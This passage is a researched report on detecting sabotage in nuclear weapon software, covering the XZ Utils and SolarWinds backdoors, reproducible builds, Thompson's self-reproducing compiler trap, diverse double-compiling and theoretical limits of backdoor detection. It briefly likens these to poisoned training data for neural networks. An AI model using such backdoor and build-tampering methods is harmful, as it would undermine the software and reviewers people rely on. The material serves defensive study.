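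Whoever attacked XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems, was much more patient. Lasse Collin maintained the program as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. In 2022, other accounts that nobody has publicly tied to real people complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin, who wrote that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, gave Jia Tan a larger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

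Early in 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor. The step that activated it was present only in the packaged releases. On affected machines, the holder of a particular secret key could run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most stable Linux systems had not yet adopted the new versions.

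The project had no separation of duties to stop Jia Tan from writing, approving and publishing the same changes. Its public records attributed the changes to Jia Tan, but nobody has publicly established who that was, so even a perfect history is of limited value. A weapons contractor can check its employees' identities much more thoroughly. But Jia Tan earned an experienced maintainer's trust through two years of good work, and an employee whose identity has been checked could do the same. Builders of neural networks face a similar problem with people who can influence the training, including strangers who supply examples.

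### Nuclear Enterprise Assurance

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US warheads, runs a program called *Nuclear Enterprise Assurance* to prevent, detect or mitigate the consequences of subversion of nuclear weapons and of the tools and factories used to produce them (NNSA, 2022). The program mainly targets sabotage that would stop a weapon from working when the president orders its use, or make it less reliable. It therefore covers much of what the Air Force's definition of nuclear safety leaves out, such as hidden code that disables a warhead.

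The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved that August, sets the current requirements. NNSA and its contractors must secure the supply chain against parts with malicious content and assess whether anyone has subverted weapon systems, components or codes. They must also evaluate documented evidence that no subversion has occurred. This aim is more modest than the Air Force's claim for NSCCA. The order also directs research into ways to "efficiently detect subversion", which suggests that officials consider existing methods inadequate.

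The need is growing as engineers replace old parts. Many US weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s, before designers used much digital technology, according to NNSA (2026), a summary of a ten-year plan for managing cyber risks in weapons and the equipment that makes and tests them. In 2023, officials quoted by ExecutiveGov said existing weapons generally contained little information technology at risk because of their age. Newer designs may contain more, so the stockpile's age will not protect it for much longer.

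The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA had been slow to manage these risks. GAO checked whether NNSA followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibilities and keeping a risk strategy. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that NNSA had not fully implemented any of them for manufacturing equipment and building controls. NNSA had done better with technology inside weapons or in contact with them, but had no risk strategy for threats specific to that technology. Contractors are supposed to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, yet three of the seven contractors did not believe that their contracts required it.

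GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) found that work on risks to specific weapons and manufacturing equipment was still at an early stage. MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reports NNSA's estimate that its sites could have hundreds of thousands of manufacturing and control systems, which it had not fully inventoried. Reviewers cannot check a machine for sabotage if they do not know it exists, and a compromised machine could alter a part whose design is sound.

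GAO has since closed all nine recommendations from its 2022 audit as implemented. NNSA wrote a strategy for weapons technology in September 2023, and a year later it issued rules requiring contractors to monitor their subcontractors. GAO relied mostly on these documents and a budget case, so its decision is good evidence that the rules exist but weaker evidence that every site follows them. Supply chains were still a concern in January 2026, when the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) made two suggestions to reduce the whole department's exposure to potentially malicious or counterfeit equipment. These audits assessed how well officials manage risk, and none of the auditors planted a flaw to see whether anyone would find it.

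## Rebuilding the program from source and comparing the bits

A saboteur can bypass source code review if the developer can deliver a program that wasn't compiled from the reviewed source. Someone could tamper with the object code on the machine that compiles it, or swap it afterwards. The Air Force therefore wants NSCCA to end with the reviewers compiling the source themselves and checking that the result exactly matches the delivered program.

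The Department of the Air Force says reviewers "should" make this final comparison, and in its manuals "should" is weaker than "shall". It does require the main preparation, which is for reviewers to assemble their own tools.

### What a match proves

The Verification Organization first puts together a tool chain, the compiler and other programs that turn source code into object code. The developer should hand over only what the reviewers need to duplicate its setup. Everything else should come from the original supplier, such as a tool company or a public repository, and the reviewers' report has to explain how they obtained it. Their tools should match the developer's, because different compilers, or even different versions of one compiler, often translate the same source into different instructions.

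The reviewers then recompile the source and compare their object code with the developer's. If the files differ, they can find out where by *disassembling* both, which turns the machine instructions back into readable text. They compare every bit because changing even one can matter. On the Intel-type processors in most PCs, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Flipping that bit in a routine that checks an authorization code could make the routine reject the valid code and accept all others.

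A match proves that the delivered program is what this tool chain produces from the reviewed source. Whatever the reviewers learned from reading the source and testing their own build therefore holds for the developer's file too. The match also shows that nobody compiled different source, edited the object code or changed the output by interfering with the developer's build machine, unless the same interference reached the reviewers' machine.

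A match is not evidence that the source is harmless. Åkesson's contest program would compile to the same bits on different machines with the same tools, and every copy would accept the fake warhead. A match also would not reveal a corrupted compiler if both teams had obtained the same corrupted version from its supplier.

The Air Force may install only software identical to the certified version, and it can repeat the bit comparison after the review to show that the two match. When developers copy critical software to a write-once disc, they must check the disc against the original with a different program from the one that wrote it, so that a single faulty or malicious program cannot both corrupt the copy and report it as correct.

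Updates are harder, because engineers sometimes have to rebuild critical software whose source hasn't changed, for example when it shares a build with something they did change. The Department of the Air Force then asks the developer for evidence that the critical part is identical to the certified version, possibly by comparing intermediate stages of the build. This is a good check, but the evidence comes from the organization whose build machine might be compromised. If the program office changes the tool chain, a new compiler may alter instructions throughout the program, and the old certified file is then of little use as a reference. Software that would normally need NSCCA should then go through it again, with reviewers concentrating on the effects of the new tools.

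Reviewers need a different kind of comparison for custom chips. Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language much like source code, but the manufacturer returns a piece of silicon, so there is no file to compare. The Verification Organization must show that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the description, meaning that it computes what the description specifies.

### Why honest builds have to match

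The method fails if two untampered builds of the same source differ, which they often do. Many build tools write the current time or the name of the build folder into the finished file. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a Debian Linux developer, lists these as the usual reasons for mismatches and adds of the remaining causes that "somewhere in there there might be backdoors". A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless differences in every comparison will eventually stop investigating them, and the eight bytes of a 64-bit trigger would not stand out among the timestamps.

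One remedy is to strip out the known harmless differences before comparing. Debian has a tool that removes timestamps and file ordering from archives, according to *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025). Removing a date that the program never reads is reasonable, but each further exemption adds risk, because a saboteur who knows what the tool ignores could hide changes there.

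The Department of the Air Force prefers to remove the causes of variation, so it asks developers to write software that is reproducible both when compiled and when run. Reproducibility at run time is necessary because reviewers compare stored files, while the processor runs whatever is in memory. The ban on just-in-time compilation also helps, because that technique creates instructions after the program starts, and no earlier comparison could have covered them.

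Weapon software must also use the same memory layout every time it starts, including after a reset or a loss of power. The Air Force also discourages *dynamic linking*, in which a program connects itself to separately stored routines while it is starting up or running, particularly if the routines can land in different places. If the layout varied, a hidden function could depend on an arrangement that never came up in the reviewers' tests. Ordinary computers vary the layout on purpose, because flaws are harder to exploit when an outside attacker can't predict where things are in memory. Weapon software gives up that protection to keep its layout the same.

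### How far ordinary software has come

Outside the military, programmers call this property a *reproducible build*. Levsen defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the finished files. The idea appeals to people who distribute free software because most users install a ready-made program and have to trust that it matches the public source.

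Debian has gone furthest among the large projects. Levsen's service takes each package that Debian distributes, recreates the recorded build environment and tries to produce the same file. In May 2026 it succeeded for 97.2 percent of the packages for standard PC processors in Debian's next release, leaving 512 source packages that it could not fully reproduce. The figure for the current stable release was 95.6 percent. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reported that none of the largest Linux distributions enforced reproducibility, but Debian now partly enforces it. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages" and that the project's software had begun to block new packages that fail the test and existing packages that used to pass but no longer do. Older failures can stay for now,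 and Gevers's follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), allowed for exceptions on request.

Rates elsewhere vary. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of the Nix software collection taken between 2017 and 2023. Between 69 and 91 percent matched bit for bit, with the share rising over time. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* reports a study in which only 25 percent of 14,156 files from the main repository for Java components matched. Rates are also low for Python packages, and *No Snake Oil* (2026) gives timestamps in the archives as the main cause. These studies used different tests, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that reproducibility depends mostly on whether somebody has done the tedious work of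 removing timestamps and other details that vary between builds, which a weapons program can order its contractors to do.

Age is a more difficult problem for weapons because a missile stays in service for decades. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined a catalogue of free Android apps and found that the main obstacle to reproducing an old app was getting it to build at all, which became harder as time passed. This problem can be avoided. Malka and colleagues could still rebuild over 99 percent of their packages, some of them years old, using the Nix system, which records exactly which tools each package needs. A missile's program office would have to preserve the whole tool chain for as long as anyone might want to repeat the comparison.

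Free software does have one advantage over the Air Force here, because many people can repeat the check. An NSCCA has a single Verification Organization, so if someone corrupts its rebuild, there is no second one to expose the problem. Levsen asked his audience to set up their own rebuilding services, adding, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Independent checks are hard to count, though. The developer of a tool that shows users how much of their system is reproducible wrote in Reproducible Builds' *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* that he had held back from displaying how many parties had confirmed a package, because one party can run several servers.

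### SolarWinds: a change during the build

SolarWinds sells software for monitoring computer networks. In December 2020 the public learned that official updates to its main product, Orion, had been delivering a backdoor to customers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intruders had probably been inside the company's systems since September 2019.

The attackers did not change SolarWinds's stored source code. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes a malicious program on a server that SolarWinds used for compiling. The program checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. When one had, it replaced a single source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It made the swap only if the original was the file the attackers expected, presumably because a failed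 build would have led developers to look for the cause. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings about their own code.

Reading the source would not have revealed the SolarWinds sabotage, because the files in storage were clean. The digital signature didn't help either, because SolarWinds itself had signed the sabotaged component, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*.

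If honest builds of Orion matched, an independent rebuild from the stored source on a clean machine would have exposed the attack, because the rebuilt program would have lacked the backdoor. Otherwise, the reviewers would have had to pick out the backdoor from the ordinary differences, which was probably feasible. CrowdStrike printed some of the injected source next to code recovered from the shipped program, and the two are almost the same and quite readable.

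The result would have depended on which machine the reviewers used. If they had cloned the company's build server to save time, they would have copied the malicious program too, and it could have made the same swap in their build. Their file would then have matched the sabotaged one exactly. The Air Force's rule that reviewers get their tools from the original suppliers makes the comparison work in this case. Orion's customers could not have done the check because they did not have the source.

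### XZ Utils: a change in the release package

The attacker who became a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils used a different gap. Free software projects usually keep their source in a public *repository*, which records every change. For each new version, they also publish a *release package*, an archive that the maintainer assembles. Many Linux distributions compile their programs from the release package.

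The XZ backdoor had two parts. The malicious object code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, and did nothing by itself. The instructions that unpacked it and built it into the library were only in the release package, according to Freund's announcement, quoted in Walton's *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* (2024). They were well hidden there because release packages normally contain some files that the repository lacks. According to *The xz attack shell script*, these include the generated scripts that prepare a program for compiling, and the attacker added an altered support file for those scripts.

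Anyone who rebuilt XZ from the release package would have got a perfect match with the official build, because both builds start from the same package and so either both contain the backdoor or neither does. A contributor to a LibrePlanet (2024) mailing list made this point about the checking command in Guix, another Linux distribution. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, found that XZ rebuilt identically in all 17 snapshots of the Nix collection he sampled.

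Malka proposed building the program twice, once from the release package and once from the repository, and comparing the results. With a clean version of XZ, the two libraries were identical. They were also identical with the backdoored version, because the attacker had designed the backdoor for other Linux distributions and it stayed inactive when the build environment did not resemble one of its targets. The libraries differed only after Malka changed a setting to activate the backdoor, with 258 kilobytes from the release package and 210 from the repository. The test works, but he had to know about the backdoor to get this result, and he acknowledges that the test detects only changes that affect the finished program.

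An NSCCA team would be in a better position, because it compares its rebuild with the file that will go into the weapon. If the backdoor had been active on the developer's machine, a rebuild from the repository would not have matched. If it had been dormant, the delivered program would have been clean, although a later change of tools might have activated it.

Malka points out that legitimate packages differ from their repositories too often for a direct comparison to be a useful alarm. The PostgreSQL database project has instead made its packaging step reproducible, so anyone can regenerate the release package and check it.

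The Air Force's guidance on the final comparison doesn't specify which copy of the source the reviewers should start from. They would do best to take it directly from the signed record of changes and generate any further files themselves. They would also have to closely examine material that people don't usually think of as code. The Department of the Air Force counts scripts and data files as software if they affect what the weapon does in operation, but build scripts and test files do so only indirectly, and a busy reviewer could easily decide that they fall outside the definition.

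## The compiler attack and its countermeasures

Rebuilding a program from its source can expose a file that someone altered after the review. But the rebuild requires a compiler, which is itself a compiled program. Engineers have known since the 1970s that a compiler can add a backdoor to the programs it translates, including new copies of itself, even if all the source code is clean. This is the trusting-trust attack, and it defeats the kind of rebuild the Air Force recommends.

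### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the attack famous in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours. He gave the lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), and published it ten months later. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) builds up the attack in three stages.

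He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This sounds impossible, because a program that quoted its full text would have to quote the quotation too. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as data. It also works in English:

> Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

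Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line again. Thompson needed two properties of self-reproducing programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can copy any amount of extra material along with themselves.

The next stage shows that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. Programmers wrote the Unix C compiler in C, so each version compiled the next. In C, a backslash and a letter represent a character that has no printed form, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose the programmers want to add `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. An old compiler will reject any source that contains `\v`, including the source of the new compiler, so they have to write the number once:

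```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;      /* compiled once */
if (c == 'v') return '\v';    /* used from then on */
```

After they compile the version with the number and install the result, they can switch to the other line. The installed compiler translates `'\v'` into 11, and so does every compiler descended from it. The number is no longer in the source, but each compiler copies it into the object code of the next.

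In the final stage, Thompson used the same effect for sabotage. He altered the compiler so that when it compiled Unix's login program, it added code to accept a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this trap, so he added another that responded to the compiler's own source by inserting both traps. This is where he needed the self-reproducing program. He could then delete both traps from the source:

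| Build | Compiler's source | Compiled with | Resulting compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Clean | Clean compiler | Clean |
| The attack | Contains both traps | Clean compiler | Contains both traps |
| Every later build | Clean | Compiler with both traps | Contains both traps |

A reviewer could read every line of the login program and the compiler, recompile both, and still get a login program that accepts Thompson's password. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

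Thompson tried the attack inside Bell Labs, but accounts of what happened differ. David A. Wheeler's doctoral thesis on the attack, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), reports that Thompson subverted another group at the laboratory, that nobody detected it, and that the compiler never left Bell Labs. *Trusting Trust*, personal notes by thaliaarchi that cite online comments, reports that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes are second-hand, whereas Wheeler had received comments from Thompson, but the detail is plausible. In neither account did anyone find the trap by reading source code. A compiler that grows with every build would also fail a bit-for-bit comparison with its predecessor, so a more careful saboteur would have avoided that mistake.

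### The Air Force's earlier warning

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" about the security of Multics, an early operating system that many users could share, and asked readers to help him identify it. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), by two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell. It considered how an intruder might hide a "trap door", their term for a backdoor. An intruder who alters object code leaves nothing for readers of the source to find, but loses the change as soon as someone recompiles the program. A trap door in the compiler solves this problem by reinserting the alteration during recompilation.

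Multics was a good target because most of its core was written in PL/I. The PL/I compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could keep reinserting the trap door in itself. Karger and Schell thought this trap door would be much more complicated than others but still practical.

The Multics history website Multicians describes the warning as a few lines in the report and adds that nobody ever discovered a back door in the later version of the system. This is weak evidence that none existed, since a compiler trap door is designed to survive the usual searches. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered their demonstration of subversion by malicious software much more important than any individual flaw they had found in Multics.

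### Why the nuclear rebuild would still match

Suppose a compiler on the market contains a trap that responds to the routine in a missile's software that checks launch messages. The developer compiles clean source, and the compiler adds a comparison with a secret value. The Department of the Air Force wants the reviewers to use the same tool chain as the developer and to obtain it from the original supplier. They therefore get the same compiler, compile the same source and produce the same bits, including the backdoor. (Reviewers who retrained a neural network on the same poisoned data would face a similar problem.)

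The other checks would probably miss it too. The source is clean, and testers are no more likely to guess the secret value than before. The added instructions don't belong to any statement in the source, so tests could reach full statement coverage without running them. A tool that measured coverage of the machine instructions would be more likely to expose them.

Reviewers could also disassemble the program and check it against the source. The Air Force suggests disassembly "as necessary" during the final comparison, but if the files are identical, there is no obvious reason to do it. According to Wheeler, Thompson also corrupted the disassembler at Bell Labs so that it hid the trap, so reviewers should use a disassembler from somewhere else. The Air Force insists on small, single-purpose routines for Critical Signals, which would make the disassembled code easier to read.

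Requiring the reviewers to use a different compiler would not solve the problem, because it would produce different object code, and it is extremely difficult to show that two different pieces of object code always behave the same way. Because both teams must use the same tools, their object code can be compared bit for bit, but this comparison cannot expose a corrupted compiler.

### Blind buys

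The Air Force does not certify compilers. It says that tools used with nuclear software should be mature and come from a reputable source, and the Safety Center may reject a tool or supplier based on threat intelligence. A tool's maturity, like an operating system's, is only weak evidence against a deliberate trap.

The main protection is a rule that developers must obtain compilers in a way that prevents anyone from deliberately inserting malicious code into a weapon. The Air Force gives the example of *blind buys*, purchases in which neither the toolmaker nor any malicious outsider can tell that the buyer will use the tool for a nuclear weapon system. Reviewers check that the developer followed the rule, unless the developer has included the tools in a plan for managing supply chain risks.

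Blind buys work best against someone at the supplier who wants to send a corrupted copy to only the weapons program. If the saboteur can't tell which customer is the weapons program, they have to corrupt every copy, which gives every customer a chance to discover the sabotage. Developers could strengthen this protection by checking that their copy is identical to those of unrelated customers.

Blind buys do little to stop a saboteur who is willing to corrupt every copy. Thompson's trap was triggered by the program being compiled, so it would have worked no matter who compiled it. The XZ attacker also released a backdoor to everyone and relied on the software to activate it only on certain systems. Thompson knew the login program well, but a saboteur targeting a missile this way would have to know roughly what its source code looks like. Keeping weapon source code secret may therefore be a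 better defence than keeping the purchase secret, although a spy at the developer could pass on the code.

A trap of this kind can also stop working if the target program changes. Wheeler calls this fragility, but notes that an attacker can include many narrow traps so that some still work. Weapon software probably changes less often than most commercial programs, which would make the attacker's job easier.

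Blind buys are irrelevant to an insider who tampers with the developer's compiler after delivery, but the rebuild should catch that.

It may also be hard to keep a purchase blind for the decades that a missile stays in service. The developer may need technical support, and may send the supplier samples of code that the compiler handles badly. If the weapon uses an unusual processor, the compiler will have few other customers. The reviewers also need the same version, and a supplier that receives two separate orders for an old release might wonder why.

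### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's solution is to test the compiler itself. Henry Spencer described the idea in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it *diverse double-compiling*, worked out the conditions under which it is valid, and gave the first public demonstration.

Call the compiler under test A. The tester needs A's source code and the source code of its parent, P, the compiler that supposedly produced A. P is often an earlier version of A, or a compiler built from the same source. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T, and then takes three steps:

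1. Compile P's source with T. The result is called stage 1.
2. Compile A's source with stage 1. The result is called stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the original object code of A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will look nothing like P's original object code, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But both are translations of the same source, so they should do the same job. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Stage 1 and P are compilers, so their output is another program, and they should produce exactly the same one when given A's source.

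Suppose the tester applies the method to Thompson's compiler. Its source is clean, and T comes from people who had nothing to do with his traps. T therefore translates the source into a clean stage 1, which produces a clean stage 2. Thompson's object code still contains the traps, so the comparison fails.

### What a match proves

Wheeler expressed the argument in formal logic and used an automatic theorem prover to find the proofs. The main proof assumes that T translates P's source accurately and that P's source describes a compiler that would translate A's source accurately. If stage 2 is then identical to A, A's object code *corresponds* to its source, meaning that A always behaves as its source specifies, provided that the machine it runs on works correctly.

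T can be slow and can even contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect these compilations. The same condition applies to the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files. T must also support any non-standard language features that P's source uses.

A separate proof shows that an untampered compiler will match, but only under further assumptions. P's source must describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, the original P must correspond to its source, and the tester must reproduce the original build settings. A mismatch therefore shows only that at least one assumption is false. The cause could be sabotage, an ordinary bug or a missing setting, and finding out which can take a long time.

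As with any rebuild, reviewers still have to read A's source, and P's source if it is different. Wheeler describes a *pop-up attack*, in which someone adds a self-reproducing trap to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the trap survives in version 3's object code. The test would still give a match if it used version 2's source as the parent, because that source would reproduce the trap. Reviewers who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 would find nothing wrong, so Wheeler recommends running the test on every release and examining every change to the source.

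The method depends on T not containing the same trap as A. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that their result concerns accidental errors. Two teams may well misunderstand the same difficult part of a specification, but they are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing trap by accident.

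This is convincing for accidents, but a saboteur could deliberately put matching traps in both compilers. Wheeler therefore suggests choosing a T that shares no code with A and is ideally older, because a compiler written before A existed is unlikely to contain a trap aimed at it. Running the test on a different type of computer or repeating it with several trusted compilers also helps, since the attacker would have to corrupt all of them. Wheeler compares the result to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, unless someone has formally proved T correct.

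### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GNU compiler, GCC, as T. The results didn't match, and he eventually traced this to two faults in tcc. One made it mishandle certain small numbers, so some instructions took up six bytes instead of three, although they did the same thing. The other was that tcc never set the two spare bytes in a type of number that uses ten bytes but occupies twelve, so those bytes contained whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler worked around both faults, the files were identical. The test had usefully found two bugs, but establishing that they weren't sabotage took a lot of work.

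Wheeler next tested two small Lisp compilers written by a researcher named Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves exactly from the correct source, so recompiling them would not have revealed the sabotage. Stage 2 matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. In the differences, Wheeler found instructions that a correct compiler would not need, which checked whether the input was a login program and, if so, inserted special code.

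He then tested GCC, using an Intel compiler as T. An attempt to check the GCC that came with Fedora Linux had failed because the distributors had not recorded enough about how they built it, so Wheeler built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4. He chose that version partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer ones. The comparison also failed at first. One cause was that GCC's build process copied a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. Once he had corrected this, every bit matched.

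The GCC trial is good evidence that the method works on a full-size compiler. It isn't evidence that the copies of GCC that people were using were clean, because Wheeler tested a copy he had built himself. He also left out the separate programs that GCC relies on to finish its output, such as the assembler, although he argued that testers could include them with more effort. The only sabotage he detected was in a tiny compiler that he already knew to be corrupt.

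### Could the Air Force use it?

Diverse double-compiling would fit the existing rules quite well. The Air Force could test a compiler once, and the developer and reviewers could then both use it as they do now, so their builds would still match. The Air Force would have to repeat the test only when the program changed compilers.

The main obstacle is getting the source code of the compiler and its parent, which a commercial supplier may not want to hand over. The Air Force requires developers to review the source of commercial software that goes into a weapon, but it exempts compilers. Wheeler suggests that suppliers could give their source to an independent body, which would run the test and publish a digital fingerprint of each compiler that passed. He also suggests that governments could refuse to build critical software with compilers they cannot test.

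A determined attacker would try to corrupt T as well. Wheeler thinks the defender has the advantage, because the attacker has to guess which compiler the defender will choose and plant a trap in it with the same effect. But his own difficulty in finding a compiler that could handle GCC suggests that there may be few candidates, which makes guessing easier. The Air Force could avoid this problem by writing a private compiler, which would only have to compile one program and could be slow.

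A formally verified compiler could also serve as T, even if it lacks features that the weapon's developers want. Wheeler mentions CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C. Its developers have proved, with computer assistance, that its output does what the source specifies. However, the proof does not rule out a trap added when someone compiles the verified compiler itself.

### Building up from a seed

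Programmers can also avoid relying on an existing compiler by building one from a *seed*, a piece of object code small enough for people to check by hand. They use the seed to build a slightly more capable tool from source, use that tool to build a better one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Free software developers call the result a *bootstrappable build*, and in 2016 some of them started a project to promote the idea.

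In 2022, the Linux distribution Guix became able to build its software starting from a seed program of just 357 bytes. Written in hexadecimal, the notation programmers use for raw bytes, that is 714 digits, or about ten lines of text. Several specialists could independently work out what each instruction does. Nobody could do that for the object code of a modern compiler, which is many megabytes long.

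From the seed, the chain goes through several stages to a simple C compiler. Recent versions of large compilers need features that small ones lack, so the chain may have to go through older versions to reach a modern one. For example, the last version of GCC that tcc can compile is 4.7, which can compile later ones. Finding such a path can be difficult, and the whole process may take a long time to run.

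Some languages still have gaps in the chain. The build tool Gradle depends on the language Kotlin, and Kotlin needs both Gradle and an earlier copy of itself. The Air Force recommends Ada as well as C and C++, so a program that used Ada would need a complete chain for it too.

A bootstrapped compiler has no large, unreadable ancestor in which a trap could hide. One of the intermediate tools could still have a trap in its source code, so reviewers have to read the source code of all of them. This is a lot of reading, but many organizations can share the results of a single review. The weapon's developers don't have to adopt the bootstrapped compiler, because reviewers could use it as T to test the commercial compiler that the developers prefer.

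### Trust in hardware

The 357-byte seed still needs an operating system to load it and a processor to run it. Wheeler proposes extending his test to the operating system, if its source code is available, by treating it as part of the compiler. Testers would do this on a separate computer so that the system under test could not hide anything from them.

Processors are a harder problem. Many contain *microcode*, built-in instructions that control how the processor carries out a program's instructions. Thompson warned that a well-installed bug there "will be almost impossible to detect". Wheeler points out that microcode is software, so the test can cover it if the manufacturer provides the source. But manufacturers may have little reason to give it to a buyer who is trying to remain anonymous.

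The Air Force's software rules also cover custom chips and programmable logic chips. A tool translates the engineers' description of a chip into a design, and someone could corrupt that tool as they could a compiler. For custom chips, reviewers must show that the chip is logically equivalent to its description. This check is somewhat better than the software rebuild because it compares the product with its source, not with another product of the same tool. It should therefore detect a corrupted design tool, as long as the tool that checks equivalence isn't corrupted too.

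The physical chip could still differ from the design. Wheeler considered whether testers could compare chips as they compare files, perhaps with electron microscopes. Real chips have small, harmless defects, so a sensitive comparison would raise many false alarms. Manufacturers also alter layouts during production without telling the designers, whose contracts may forbid them to see the final version. Even if one chip passed, another made in the same factory at the same time could be different, so inspectors could not clear the processors in a whole fleet of missiles by examining one of them.

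## What theory says about finding hidden functions in code

Inspection, independent rebuilding and compiler tests all rely on reviewers' judgement to recognize sabotage. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can write an automatic checker that reliably reports, for every program, whether it contains a backdoor. Their proofs still allow firm conclusions about a particular program. How much a reviewer can establish depends largely on whether they have to accept code that people can't read.

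### No checker works on every program

A property of a program is *semantic* if it concerns behaviour, such as whether the program ever stops, and *syntactic* if it concerns the text, such as whether the program contains an "if" statement. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide a semantic property correctly for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs can send a Launch signal without authorization and others can't, so Rice's theorem covers the question certifiers most want to answer.

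The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no method can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for unauthorized launches. To find out whether some program Q finishes, an engineer could write a new program that runs Q, sealed off from everything else, and then sends Launch. The new program launches only if Q finishes, so checking it would also show whether Q finishes. This would work for every Q, which Turing showed is impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

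Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, gave a more direct argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). A virus is a program that spreads by infecting other programs. Cohen supposed that a procedure D could always identify one. He then imagined a program P that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D reports no virus, and does nothing if D reports one, so D is wrong either way. The argument also works if P sends a Launch signal instead of spreading.

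Cohen later argued in a broader account, *Computer Viruses* (1987), that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other questions about malicious software that no general method can answer, including whether a program has behaviour that waits for a trigger.

Cohen's program would be hard to use against a real review, because P has to contain a working copy of D. NSCCA reviewers keep their procedures secret from the developer, so a saboteur wouldn't have D to copy. A different checker might also classify P correctly. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) sensibly concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that researchers should look for methods that work well in practice.

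### Proofs about one program

Rice and Cohen considered a single method that must give the right answer about every program. A certifier has only one program to assess, and may reject it without being sure it is harmful.

A tool could, for example, pass only programs in which every call to the launch routine comes directly after a check for both human affirmations. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the tool would wrongly reject some harmless programs that are arranged differently. For a weapon, such a mistake only means that the developer has to rewrite some code.

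Turing and Rice also assumed machines with unlimited memory. A weapon's computer has a fixed amount, so a program running on it has a finite number of *states*, the different possible contents of its memory. In principle, someone could follow it through every state and every input and see whether any unauthorized sequence leads to a launch. In practice, the number of states grows far too fast:

| Memory | Number of states | Time to visit them all at a billion a second |
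|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 256 | Less than a microsecond |
| 4 bytes | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 8 bytes | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 16 bytes | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |
| 1 kilobyte | About 10²⁴⁶⁶ | More than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years |

Every extra byte multiplies the number of possible states by 256, so 34 bytes have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Many of these states never arise when the program runs, but finding out which ones can arise is part of the problem.

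A proof avoids this by covering many states at once. Suppose the launch routine sends the signal only if two stored flags are set. Suppose also that only the code handling the crew's two switches can set those flags, and that it sets each one only when someone operates the corresponding switch. Then the program can't launch without both switches, whatever the rest of its memory contains. This argument applies to all 10²⁴⁶⁶ states of a one-kilobyte program.

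The hard part is proving that nothing else can set the flags, which means considering every instruction that writes to memory. The Air Force's ban on global variables, its hardware protection and its single-purpose routines make this easier. The proof that the CompCert compiler translates faithfully is evidence that people can do this kind of work for a sizable real program, although it took experts with computer assistance.

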